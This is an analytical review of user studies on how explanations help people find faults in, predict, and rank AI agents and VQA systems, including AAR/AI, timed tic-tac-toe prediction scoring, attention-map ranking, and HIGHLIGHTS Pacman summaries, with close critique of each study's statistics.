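The AAR/AI group earned credit equivalent to 2.3 of the ten faults, about three times the control group's 0.8. This difference in recall is large, at 1.1 standard deviations, and more people in the AAR/AI group than in the control group found each fault. Khanna and colleagues write that the AAR/AI group was almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but their figure, 5.9, is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities.

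The evidence on precision is weaker. The difference is half a standard deviation, with a p-value just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and it isn't significant for either type of fault alone. Some of the reports that lowered precision may also have been valid. The researchers told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem, but a fair complaint about the agent's strategy would have scored nothing.

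### What could explain the gain

AAR/AI participants submitted 2.1 times as many reports as the control group, and each report earned about 1.4 times as much credit. Most of the gain in recall therefore came from submitting more reports.

The row rule may be responsible for part of this, since having to finish each row could have pushed people to write something about every part of the tree. Consistent with that, everyone in the AAR/AI group submitted at least nine reports, while someone in the control group submitted only two. Some of what the AAR/AI group wrote didn't claim a fault. The researchers counted 70 labels such as "no problem" in the group's roughly 435 reports.

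AAR/AI participants may also have found more faults because they spent significantly longer on both decisions. The researchers compared the groups by faults found and by credit per report, but not by faults found per minute. Both groups had the same time limits, so members of the control group could have kept looking but chose to stop. Keeping people at the task would still be a benefit of the questions, but an instruction to check every row and take at least half an hour might work just as well.

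The writing may have helped people think, as the researchers suggest. For example, explaining a suspicious number could lead someone to notice that it breaks a rule of the game. But participants who wrote more also had more chances to earn the point for description, and their extra answers would have shown the scorers which group they were in. People whose labels named concepts from AI, arithmetic or the game tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.54, but this may be because people who already understand a fault find it easier to name.

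To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need more groups. One could follow the row rule without answering the extra questions, and another could answer the questions in a fixed amount of time. The experiment is good evidence that the whole package helps people find this kind of fault, but it doesn't show which part helps. People who used the package did not find it significantly more demanding, although 14 of the 65 participants did not complete the workload survey.

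### From finding faults to ranking agents

The participants in this experiment knew from the start that the agent would lose, and their task was to find its faults. They never had to say how good it was. Someone ranking agents also has to decide how much each fault matters, and P01 misjudged this in the ranking study.

Even if every fault mattered equally, a large increase in recall would improve rankings only modestly. Suppose one agent has ten faults and another has fifteen, and a person ranks them by the number of faults found, tossing a coin when the numbers are equal. If the person has an independent 8% chance of finding each fault, as in the control group, they will order the agents correctly about 61% of the time. With a 23% chance, as in the AAR/AI group, they will do so about 70% of the time. Nearly tripling recall adds only nine percentage points because both counts are still small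 and vary a lot by chance. These estimates are also optimistic because they assume the person knows which of their reports are correct. In the experiment, most reports earned no credit, and participants had no way to tell which ones did.

AAR/AI could still help people rank agents in ways that a count of faults doesn't capture. Asking the same questions about every agent would make the notes easier to compare, and could stop people from studying one agent closely and barely looking at another. It might also lead different people to more similar verdicts, which was part of the original reason for adapting the army's method. Khanna and colleagues did not test for agreement, and their figures don't clearly show it. The standard deviation of recall was 16 percentage points with AAR/AI and 10.5 without, but the control group's scores had less room to vary because many were close to zero. Relative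 to the average, the spread was smaller with AAR/AI.

The questions may have these benefits, but they take time. In the study by Mai and colleagues, going through the loop eight times for a single game took about 50 minutes, or roughly six minutes per loop. At that rate, even one loop per game would take more than an hour and a half for a full round robin among six agents. In the ranking study, people who watched many games made fewer mistakes than those who studied a few closely. If the questions leave time for fewer games, they could make a participant's ranking worse while improving their understanding of each agent.

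All three AAR/AI studies used a single agent, so they can't show which effect is larger. A direct test would have two groups, one with the questions and one without, rank the same agents in the same total time, and would compare their total ranking losses. Time spent answering the questions would have to count toward that total, because people using them to choose an agent in practice would spend that time too.

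## A timed study with eighty-six people, and how the scoring rule changed its result

In the AAR/AI experiment, the group that found more faults had also spent longer looking for them. Koujalgi and colleagues prevented this difference by giving everyone the same number of minutes for every game. They reused the enlarged tic-tac-toe, the mutated agents and the three score displays from the ranking study by Dodge and colleagues, and added a control group, which that study lacked.

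The study's 86 participants ranked agents, compared them and predicted an agent's next moves, but the paper reports only the predictions. Brief searches in October 2026 found no later publication of the ranking or comparison results, so the study can't show how well people rank agents under its protocol. It is still useful for showing how to run a more rigorous ranking study and how much a finding can depend on how researchers score the answers.

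### What the researchers fixed

The researchers recruited people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students because they wanted participants who weren't AI experts. They randomly assigned each person to one of eight groups, which covered the full set of display combinations that Dodge and colleagues had recommended. Each two-hour session began with a tutorial led by a researcher, in which participants played a game against one agent, watched that agent play another, and learned how the displays and tasks worked.

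Participants then did the three tasks in random order. Each task had four games, with five minutes for each of the first three and nine and a half for the last. Anyone who finished early had to wait, because the screen stayed locked until a researcher gave everyone in the room a two-letter password. After each game, participants answered two AAR/AI questions, one about what had happened and one about whether the explanation had helped. The researchers left out the other AAR/AI questions to avoid tiring people.

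| | Ranking study (2022), 10 people | Timed study, 86 people |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | Participants switched between all three | Researchers assigned one of eight combinations at random |
| Games | Participants chose the pairings and watched about 5 to 34 games | Everyone watched the same four games in each task |
| Time | Two hours, divided as participants liked | 24.5 minutes per task, with a fixed time for each game |
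| People without explanations | None | One group in eight |

These changes remove the main doubts about the 2022 comparison of displays. Nobody in the timed study could skew the results by watching far more games than the others, as P04 did. But participants also couldn't look for a missing pairing, as P09 did, or watch a surprising agent again.

Participants with more displays also had less time to study each one, because everyone had five minutes whether they saw three displays or none. The researchers couldn't tell whether people used the displays or even looked at them. Participants also had little reason to try hard, since everyone received $20 regardless of performance.

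### Right or wrong

In the prediction task, participants watched an agent called Sky play three games against different opponents. In a fourth game, they predicted Sky's next square four times and gave their reasons. They could see the displays for Sky's earlier moves, but not for the move they were predicting.

The board has 36 squares, so there were at most 36 possible answers. One passage in the paper gives 144 (9 × 4 × 4), but the second 4 is the number of pieces in a row needed to win and adds no squares.

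Of the 86 participants, 10 got the first prediction right, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. (A figure caption gives 89.5% for the fourth, which would be 77 people.) After each agent's first move, 34 squares were free, so random guessing would have produced two or three correct first predictions. Participants did better than that on the first prediction, but only about as well as guessing on the second and third.

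The first three results are examples of a floor effect, in which nearly everyone scores so low that a test can't separate good performers from bad ones. The fourth is a ceiling effect, in which nearly everyone scores too high. Both make it hard to compare groups. If only three people are right, for instance, two of them would be in the same group about a third of the time by chance. Only finding all three in one group would be surprising, since the probability of that is about 1%. With right-or-wrong scoring, Koujalgi and colleagues found no significant difference between the eight groups on any prediction.

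On the second prediction, 53 participants named square G3. Sky took D2, but G3 was also near the top of its list, so participants were not guessing at random. Right-or-wrong scoring still gave these 53 people no credit.

### Two kinds of partial credit

Koujalgi and colleagues proposed giving credit for near misses, using the agent's own scores to decide how near they were. Loss in value is the difference in score between the square the agent took and the square the person predicted:

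loss in value = value of the agent's square − value of the predicted square

Loss in rank uses the order of the squares instead. With the agent's favourite square ranked 1, it is

loss in rank = rank of the predicted square − rank of the agent's square

(The paper prints this subtraction in reverse order but reports the losses as positive numbers.) A correct prediction has a loss of 0 on both measures. Suppose that, on each of the first two predictions, the agent takes its best square and a person names the second best.

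| Prediction | Value of best square | Value of second-best square | Loss in value | Loss in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2118 | 0.2009 | 0.0109 | 1 |
| Second | 0.2438 | 0.2011 | 0.0427 | 1 |

The loss in rank is the same for both predictions, but the loss in value is four times as large for the second. Since these values are win chance minus loss chance, the second mistake gives up about four percentage points of advantage and the first only one. Loss in rank does not capture that difference, but it is easier to interpret when an agent's scores have no natural meaning.

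Both measures work only for an agent that scores its alternatives, not for one that only outputs its choice. They also treat two actions as close when the agent predicts similar results from them, even if the actions have little else in common. In Koujalgi and colleagues' basketball example, someone could group a two-point jump shot with a three-point jump shot because they look alike, or with a dunk because both score two points. A person can therefore earn credit for naming a good move without understanding why the agent rated it highly.

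### What changed with partial credit

With partial credit, the one significant result was an overall difference between the groups on the first prediction (p = 0.042). The 13 people who saw *Scores On-the-Board* together with *Scores Best-to-Worst* had a mean loss in rank of 15.4, and removing them raised the p-value to 0.68.

| Displays | Mean loss in rank, first prediction | Mean loss in rank, all four | Mean loss in value, all four |
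|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 4.4 | 0.056 |
| On-the-Board | 7.2 | 4.2 | 0.053 |
| Best-to-Worst | 7.1 | 3.9 | 0.077 |
| Through-Time | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.071 |
| Through-Time and Best-to-Worst | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.065 |
| Through-Time and On-the-Board | 9.6 | 4.3 | 0.054 |
| On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst | 15.4 | 5.9 | 0.067 |
| All three | 6.8 | 4.1 | 0.070 |

The one significant difference is that a group with explanations did unusually badly. If Sky took its top-ranked square, someone guessing at random among the 34 free squares would lose 16.5 on average, only slightly worse than this group's average loss.

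The rest of the table makes it doubtful that these two displays confuse people when shown together. People who saw both of them plus *Scores Through-Time* had a loss of only 6.8, so if the two displays do cause confusion, the third would have had to undo it. The group with the bad first prediction was also about average on the second and third, and everyone in it got the fourth right. Chance is a plausible explanation. Even if the displays made no difference, four independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time, and testing both kinds of loss makes such a result more likely.

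The study also can't rule out that the displays helped. On the first prediction, the groups with displays had an average loss of about 8.5, compared with 10.6 for the control group. That difference is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.5, judging by the published results. With only ten or eleven people in a typical group, a difference between two groups would have to be roughly nine ranks for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

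How the displays rank also depends on which kind of partial credit is used. Over all four predictions, the people who saw only *Scores Best-to-Worst* had the lowest loss in rank of any group but the highest loss in value. Most of this difference comes from the fourth prediction, where Sky had a winning move and the few people in that group who missed it lost a great deal of value.

Partial credit didn't remove the floor and ceiling effects either. When the researchers converted ranks into letter grades, with an A for the top few squares, scores on the second and third predictions moved from the floor to the ceiling. Koujalgi and colleagues point out that some clustering reflects real agreement. Many people expected Sky to make three in a row on these two questions, and most saw the winning move on the fourth. No scoring rule can separate people who give the same answer. Only the first question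 spread people out, so a researcher who wants to compare displays would do better to choose more questions like it than to refine the scoring.

The researchers tried a third measure, which treats a group's predictions as votes and compares the resulting order of squares with the agent's. On the fourth prediction, everyone in one group was correct and someone in the control group was wrong, yet rank-biased overlap, the standard formula for comparing such lists, gave the first group 0.57 out of 1 and the control group 0.65. After the researchers changed the formula, the scores were 1 and 0.955. The new scores make more sense, but each group gets only one score per prediction, so there are no individual scores to compare statistically.

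Right-or-wrong scoring can detect an explanation's benefit when the benefit is large and the questions are suitably difficult. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Their predictions were scored as right or wrong, and they were significantly more accurate with explanations from the method under test than with two other kinds of explanation or none (odds ratios between 4 and 18). The scoring rule alone therefore doesn't explain why the study of 86 people showed no clear benefit.

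### Better descriptions, but not better predictions

Koujalgi and colleagues also applied their measures to an older experiment with far fewer actions to choose from. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) asked 124 people with no AI training to predict 14 decisions by an agent. That experiment produced no clear winner and later led the research group to look for a better procedure.

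The agent controlled a tank and had to attack an object in one of four quadrants of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. For each decision, participants predicted the target and then saw the agent's choice. Everyone except the control group also saw an explanation. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others.

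One group saw reward bars, which split the agent's predicted score for each target into six parts, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a prediction. To make them, the software changed one object at a time, for example by altering its health, and coloured the object more brightly the more the agent's prediction changed. A third group saw both displays, and a fourth saw neither.

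At the end, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions on four main ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People who had seen both displays scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005).

The reward bars may have helped partly by supplying the right words. They show the score the agent expects, and 36 of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score had seen them. But the bars also showed that the agent expected to lose points for attacking friends even when it was attacking an enemy, which was hard to learn from its behaviour. The agent had sometimes attacked friends at random during training, and its estimates still allowed for that. Only eight people noticed this expected loss, and all of them had seen the bars.

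The explanations took effort to use. Among the people who saw any display, those with reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those with only saliency maps (p = 0.007). People with both displays also felt more pressed for time than would be expected from adding the separate effects of the two displays. They had far more to read, with 24 reward bars on the screen and five saliency maps for each bar. The comparison with the maps-only group is imperfect, because people with both displays could open four rows of saliency maps while the maps-only group saw one.

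On decisions 6, 9 and 11, people with both displays were the least accurate of the four groups, and the control group was the most accurate. On decision 6, one person with both displays weighed the agent's health, which objects were friends, and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target. Someone in the control group simply picked the weakest enemy and was right. Anderson and colleagues think people with both displays had too much information to process.

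That explanation is reasonable, but the pattern is weak evidence for it. With four groups and 14 decisions, each group would be the least accurate on three or four decisions on average by chance. If every order of the groups is equally likely, the chance of at least three decisions on which this group came last and the control group came first is about 11%.

The displays also seem to have helped with some decisions. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy on the map, which many people found counterintuitive. On all three decisions involving a tank, both groups with reward bars predicted more accurately than both groups without them.

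Giving partial credit did not change the overall result in this game. Loss in value matters most when the alternatives are very unequal, as they were on the first decision, where the agent valued the four targets at 31, −28, −284 and −313 points. Naming the second-best target loses 59 points and naming the third-best loses 315, although they are only one rank apart. But Koujalgi and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in loss in value (p = 0.87) or loss in rank (p = 0.59). They also built a statistical model of people's predictions from the features of each position, and the type of explanation contributed so little that it was the first variable dropped.

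A later test of the tic-tac-toe displays found a similar split between describing the agent and predicting its moves. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, gave 34 people the original interface and 35 a redesigned one, which added exact percentages and a list of the agent's top five options for its previous move. The second group described the agent better (p = 0.049, one-sided test for improvement), but its predictions were slightly worse (p = 0.089). The list seems to have misled people when the opponent's reply changed the position. On one such move, 8 of the 35 people with the new interface named the right square, compared with 20 of the 34 with the old one.

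In *Loss in Value* (2025), Hamid, Dodge and colleagues use the same data to argue that loss in value reveals more than right-or-wrong scoring. They saw differences between the interfaces on six of the 17 predictions with loss in value, but on only one with right-or-wrong scoring. However, they looked for these differences in box plots, which are poorly suited to yes-or-no answers. For example, 8 people in one group and 20 in the other predicted one move correctly. Counting correct answers makes that difference obvious, but the paper doesn't list it among those found with right-or-wrong scoring.

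### Why prediction can't stand in for ranking

A person can rank an agent correctly without being able to predict its moves. Someone who sees an agent repeatedly overlook winning moves can rank it near the bottom without knowing which square it will choose instead. People can also predict a move correctly without learning much about the agent's rank. Nearly everyone foresaw Sky's winning move on the fourth prediction, but several agents of different strength might have played it.

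Prediction tests also limit what researchers can show participants. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the objection that an explanation in such a test can't mention the agent's next action, although some explanations need to. In the study of 86 people, the scores for the coming move would have given away the answer, so participants had to work from the scores for earlier moves. Those scores can quickly go out of date, as the problem with the top-five list shows. One alternative the paper proposes is to have people pick the agent's goal from a list.

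Ranking avoids this problem because researchers can show all the scores for every move without revealing which agent is best. The displays could therefore have helped people rank the agents, even though they did not clearly help anyone predict Sky. The unpublished rankings might show whether the displays helped, since they come from the same eight groups, including one that ranked the agents without any explanations.

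## Ranking what one system is good at, with and without explanations

The rankings from the timed study remain unpublished, but an older experiment compared rankings that people made with and without explanations. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) asked people to rank four kinds of question by how well a single system answered them. In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a question about it, such as how many dogs are in the picture. Participants were ranking one system's abilities rather than several agents. Someone who has already chosen a system faces the same problem when deciding which jobs to give it.

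### Two systems and four kinds of question

The researchers tested two systems. The weaker one follows a 2017 design. It divides the image into a grid, weights each region according to the question, and picks one of 3,000 stock answers. The stronger one also detects separate objects in the image and combines the image and the question using a small version of BERT, a language model from 2018. It picks from about 3,100 stock answers, so neither system is much like current models that write their answers freely.

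| Correct answers | Action | Attribute | Object | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system | 81.2% | 70.8% | 64.5% | 45.8% |
| Stronger system | 88.4% | 86.6% | 71.8% | 60.1% |

Action questions are about what is happening in the image, and attribute questions are about properties such as colour. The order is the same for both systems and served as the reference ranking.

The explanation was an attention map, a heatmap laid over the image that shows which regions the system weighted most. The weaker system's maps were scattered, while the stronger system's were smoother and covered whole objects.

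Each system had a control group and an explanation group of ten people each. Each person took part only once and saw only one system, according to *Attention-based and Causal Explanations in Computer Vision* (Alipour, 2022), a dissertation that reprints the study. Participants came in person and went through 100 questions in 25 blocks of four, with one question of each kind per block. Everyone saw the system's top five answers, their probabilities and an overall confidence score. The explanation groups first saw the attention map and rated how helpful it was. After every block, participants ranked its four questions by how well the system seemed to understand them.

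| | Final rank correlation, control group | Final rank correlation, with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker system | 0.757 | 0.805 |
| Stronger system | 0.611 | 0.921 |

People who saw maps gave more accurate rankings for both systems, but the gain was only 0.05 for the weaker system, compared with 0.31 for the stronger one.

With only four items to rank, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.8 and Kendall's from 1 to 0.67. Alipour and colleagues don't say which correlation they used, or whether they averaged ten people's correlations or averaged the ten rankings and then calculated one correlation. Averaging the rankings first could make a group look more accurate than most of its members, as it did with the six game-playing agents.

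It is also unclear what counted as a correct answer. Participants ranked the system on the four questions in each block, but the researchers compared those rankings with its accuracy over thousands of questions. When a system gets the count question right and the action question wrong, an honest ranking of that block can disagree with the ranking by overall accuracy. If the questions were a random sample, someone who ranked each block only by which answers were right, breaking ties at random, would average a correlation of about 0.2. Participants' much higher scores suggest that they drew on what they had seen in earlier blocks, unless the researchers averaged the rankings before calculating the correlation.

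### Judging after five blocks or after twenty-five

To describe how people improved with practice, Alipour and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's correlations:

c = α · e^(−βb) + δ

Here c is the rank correlation after block b, and δ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. For a group that improves, α is negative, and a larger β means the group gets close to its ceiling sooner. The paper gives each curve's steepest slope and the ceilings for the two explanation groups (0.808 for the weaker system and 1.0 for the stronger). These values and the final correlations are enough to estimate each explanation group's correlation after earlier blocks.

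As a rough benchmark, the last row of the table below gives the average Spearman correlation that someone would get by ignoring the maps, keeping a perfect tally of right answers for each kind of question, and ranking the kinds by that tally. This correlation is almost identical for the two systems.

| | After 5 blocks | After 10 blocks | After 25 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system, with maps | about 0.65 | about 0.75 | 0.805 |
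| Stronger system, with maps | about 0.6 | about 0.75 | 0.921 |
| Perfect tally, no maps | about 0.53 | about 0.67 | about 0.82 |

After five blocks, the weaker system's maps looked at least as useful as the stronger system's. The stronger system's advantage appeared only in the second half of the session. Researchers who collect one ranking after a short session could therefore choose the wrong explanation for someone who will use a system for months.

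The researchers capped the curve's ceiling at 1.0 and the fit reached that cap, so the ceiling doesn't show that people would eventually rank the stronger system perfectly. On that curve, the group would have needed about 50 blocks to reach 0.99, twice as many as anyone completed.

The steepest slope is also a poor measure of how much the maps helped people learn. For the weaker system, it was 0.077 per block with maps and 0.011 without. At 0.011 per block, the control group could have improved by at most about 0.26 over the whole session, so it must have started at around 0.5 or higher. The group with maps seems to have started a little lower, so some of its faster learning was catching up.

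People also learn quickly at first without explanations. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of trivia questions on four topics and estimate how many questions in each set another player, either an AI system or a person, had got right. Participants who learned the true scores after each set adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that.

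### Why the stronger system's control group did worse

The stronger system's control group scored 0.611, compared with 0.757 for the weaker system's. The lower score accounts for almost half of the apparent benefit of the stronger system's maps. If both control groups had scored 0.757, the gain would have been 0.16 instead of 0.31.

The stronger system answered action and attribute questions almost equally well, but this near tie can explain only a small loss in ranking accuracy. Even someone with a perfect tally of all 25 blocks would order those two types correctly only about 57% of the time, yet a person who tossed a coin for that pair and got everything else right would still average 0.9 on Spearman's measure. The stronger system also has a wider gap between attribute and object questions, which makes that pair easier to order. These differences roughly cancel out, so the benchmark is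 the same for both systems.

People don't keep perfect tallies, though. If they mainly remember mistakes, they had fewer to remember from the stronger system, which gave about 23 wrong answers in 100 questions, compared with 34 for the weaker one. The confidence scores may also have been less informative for the stronger system, but Alipour and colleagues don't break those scores down by kind of question.

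Chance could also explain the difference. The paper doesn't report the spread of individual scores. If their standard deviation was 0.25, two groups of ten would differ by at least 0.146 about one time in five, even if the systems were equally easy to rank.

### What the p-values can support

Alipour and colleagues report p-values of 0.07 for the weaker system and 0.000000037 for the stronger one. The first is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but they call the improvement significant for both systems in their discussion.

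The tiny p-value for the stronger system is not credible as it stands. Alipour and colleagues used a t-test but don't say what counted as one observation. If each observation was a person, the two groups of ten would have had to differ by about four standard deviations to produce this p-value. If each was a block average, with 25 per group, a difference of less than two standard deviations would have been enough, so block averages seem more likely.

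But an ordinary t-test assumes that observations are independent, and the same ten people produced all 25 averages. A group that happened to include several careful people would have benefited from them in every block. People may also have repeated their earlier rankings out of habit. If any two rankings by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, a group's 250 rankings contain only about as much information as 19 independent ones.

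A safer analysis would give each person a single score, such as their average correlation over the last five blocks. The researchers could then use a permutation test, which checks how often randomly dividing the same people into two groups produces a difference at least as large as the observed one. Twenty people can form two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.00001. With the standard deviation of 0.25 assumed above, the 0.31 gain would have a p-value of around 0.01. That is reasonable evidence that the explanation group ranked the stronger system more accurately, but there is almost no such evidence for the weaker system.

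It is less clear that the maps themselves were responsible. The explanation groups had to rate a map on every question, which may have made them think harder about how the system would do. A control group that rated maps from unrelated questions would help separate these effects. The reference order was also the same for both systems, so anyone who already believed that computers are bad at counting had an advantage with both. Testing systems with different strengths would show whether people had learned about the particular system they saw.

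### Better rankings without better predictions

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021), a later study by an overlapping team, tested attention maps from a system very similar in design to the stronger one. Participants predicted whether the system would answer a question correctly, and were right 57.2% of the time without the maps and 56.9% with them. They tended to trust the system when it attended to the relevant part of the image, but it attended to that part almost as much when its answer was wrong.

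These results don't necessarily conflict with the ranking study, because knowing which kinds of question a system is best at helps little in predicting single answers. The stronger system got more than half of every kind of question right, so the best prediction was always that it would succeed. For the weaker system, predicting failure is better only for count questions. With equal numbers of each kind, switching from always predicting success to predicting failure on count questions would raise a person's accuracy from about 65.6% to 67.7%.

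Ferguson, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium*, found a similarly small gain when they told people directly, in a written summary, what another image question-answering system was good at. People read, for example, that the system was almost always right about sports and animals and almost always wrong when it had to read text. Those given the summary predicted the system's success 63.9% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those without it.

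Explanations take time, as the AAR/AI questions do. The ranking study did not account for this because it gave everyone the same 100 questions. In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) asked 90 people to predict the system's success on as many questions as they could within an hour. The control group averaged about 275 questions, while those who saw every type of explanation averaged 56. However, explanations improved predictions when the system was wrong.

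### When explanations raise every rating

A short search found no direct replication of the ranking study, though one may exist. The closest later experiment it found is in *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024), which gave image question-answering systems a known weakness by feeding them black-and-white versions of colour images. The experiment kept only questions that the systems had answered correctly in colour and now got wrong. The 160 participants saw the colour originals and did not know about the change. Half saw only the answers, and the other half also saw a written explanation for each. All participants rated how well the system handled colour, shape, material and the overall scene, from 1 to 5.

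The table averages the published ratings for the black-and-white condition over the two systems tested on each type of image.

| | Colour | Shape | Material | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated images, answers only | 1.77 | 2.20 | 2.03 | 2.07 |
| Computer-generated images, with explanations | 2.10 | 2.92 | 2.72 | 2.61 |
| Photographs, answers only | 1.72 | 2.16 | 1.73 | 1.85 |
| Photographs, with explanations | 2.31 | 2.62 | 2.32 | 2.26 |

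Explanations raised every rating, including the one for colour, which the systems couldn't see. One reason may be that the explanations still named colours, often plausibly, because a system can guess that grass is green.

Explanations changed the order of the ratings much less than their level. On computer-generated images, colour came last with or without explanations, but explanations widened the gap between it and the other abilities. On photographs, colour and material were nearly tied for last without explanations, and colour rose slightly above the overall scene with explanations. A study that collected only rankings would have missed most of the harm, because raising every rating by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. Rankings can therefore help people decide which jobs to give a system, but they can't show whether it is good enough to do any of them.

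Users also have to judge how good a system is at tasks they have never seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples across 79 tasks of people seeing a language model's right and wrong answers and inferring where else it would succeed. They found that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, especially when mistakes have serious consequences, because the models' strengths don't follow the pattern people expect.

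## Choosing the better agent from a summary of its behaviour

People judging an agent can watch only a small part of what it does, since an agent such as a self-driving car may make decisions for years. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and a policy summary is a short video or text meant to represent all the agent's behaviour. Most summaries consist of a few clips that a program picks from many simulated runs.

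The clips show behaviour but don't explain any decision. The program only chooses which behaviour people see. Its choice can make people more accurate by sparing them hours of uneventful footage, or less accurate by showing them an unrepresentative sample.

### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing people the moments when an agent's choice matters most. Their method needs access to the agent's Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's own estimate of how much reward it will collect if it takes a certain action now and then follows its policy. The importance of a situation s is the gap between the best and worst available actions:

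I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose an agent is playing Pacman, eating pellets in a maze while ghosts chase it. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a while. The table gives invented Q-values for the four possible moves.

| Situation | Up | Down | Left | Right | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ghosts nearby | 610 | 605 | 612 | 604 | 8 |
| Power pellet on the left, ghost on the right | 420 | 390 | 700 | 150 | 550 |
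| The same danger, as a poorly trained agent sees it | 400 | 395 | 405 | 390 | 15 |

The program runs the agent through 50 games, calculates the importance of every situation and keeps a list of five clips. A new situation replaces the least important one on the list if it is more important. Each clip lasts 40 steps and ends ten steps after the important moment, so viewers see what led up to it and what came next. After adding a clip, the program skips the next 50 steps to avoid overlaps.

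The five most important moments may all look alike, for example five narrow escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new moment is more important. Less important moments can stay in the summary if nothing else resembles them.

The last row of the table illustrates a limitation that Amir and Amir acknowledge. The program chooses clips using the agent's own estimates, so a danger that the agent doesn't recognise gets a low importance. The program may then leave out the moments that would reveal the agent's weakness. Two agents' summaries can also show quite different situations, which makes them harder to compare.

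### Three Pacman agents

Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The reference ranking was based on their average scores, which were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Forty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read a tutorial on the rules and had to pass a quiz. They then saw summaries of two agents side by side, without the game score, and chose the agent they would like to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

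Every participant judged all three pairs of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and the first clips from the agent's play. Seeing the first clips is like watching the agent from the start until the viewer runs out of time. In a second experiment, 48 other people compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips.

The paper shows accuracy in charts and reports the differences between methods as odds ratios.

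| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio for a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 40 | 12.1 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 48 | 3.1 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.2 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 48 | 4.2 |

If people chose correctly 70% of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.4 would raise that to about 85%, and one of 5.2 to about 92%. An odds ratio of 12.1 would take people from 50%, the score of a coin toss, to about 92%. All five differences are statistically significant. (The printed p-value for the second row, 0.001, doesn't match the test statistic beside it, which gives about 0.008.)

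The first clips were most misleading when participants compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest pair. Participants often described the strongest agent as risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that it took more chances early in the game. The clips showed its real behaviour, but people who saw only the opening could reasonably conclude that it would soon lose.

One clip could also decide a comparison. When people with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries explained how they had judged the two weakest agents, they often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker one. A summary made from another 50 simulated games might not have included that death. Everyone seems to have seen the same HIGHLIGHTS clips of a given agent, while the random clips varied from person to person. The experiments are therefore good evidence about these particular summaries but weaker evidence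 about the method. Testing the method properly would take many summaries of each agent, not just more participants.

The experiments show only that some short samples are better than others. No group watched complete games, so the experiments don't measure how much accuracy people lose by watching a summary instead.

Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the experiment with 48 people, participants chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. In the experiment with 40 people, HIGHLIGHTS significantly improved accuracy over random clips only when participants compared the middle agent with the strongest, and confidence didn't differ for that pair either. Amir and Amir suggest that people may find a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

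### Adding saliency maps to the clips

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether people choose better when they can also see what an agent is attending to. They randomly assigned 133 Mechanical Turk workers to four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and two saw random clips, and one group of each kind also saw saliency maps overlaid in green.

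The three agents were neural networks that played the Atari version of Pacman with different goals. One learned from the ordinary game score, one earned rewards only for eating power pellets, and one received an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. The researchers used the average game score as the reference and hid it from participants.

Preparation was more thorough than in the 2018 experiments. Participants read the rules, played the game themselves, and passed quizzes on the game and then on the videos. Those who would see saliency maps also answered questions about them. Participants then described each agent's strategy and named up to three objects, such as ghosts or power pellets, that they thought mattered most to it. After that, they chose the better agent in each of the three pairs. Huber and colleagues dropped 11 people from the analysis of these choices because they had not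 watched enough of the videos.

| Comparison | p-value, choosing the better agent | p-value, picking the objects that matter |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips, no maps | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips, with maps | 0.180 | 0.00003 |
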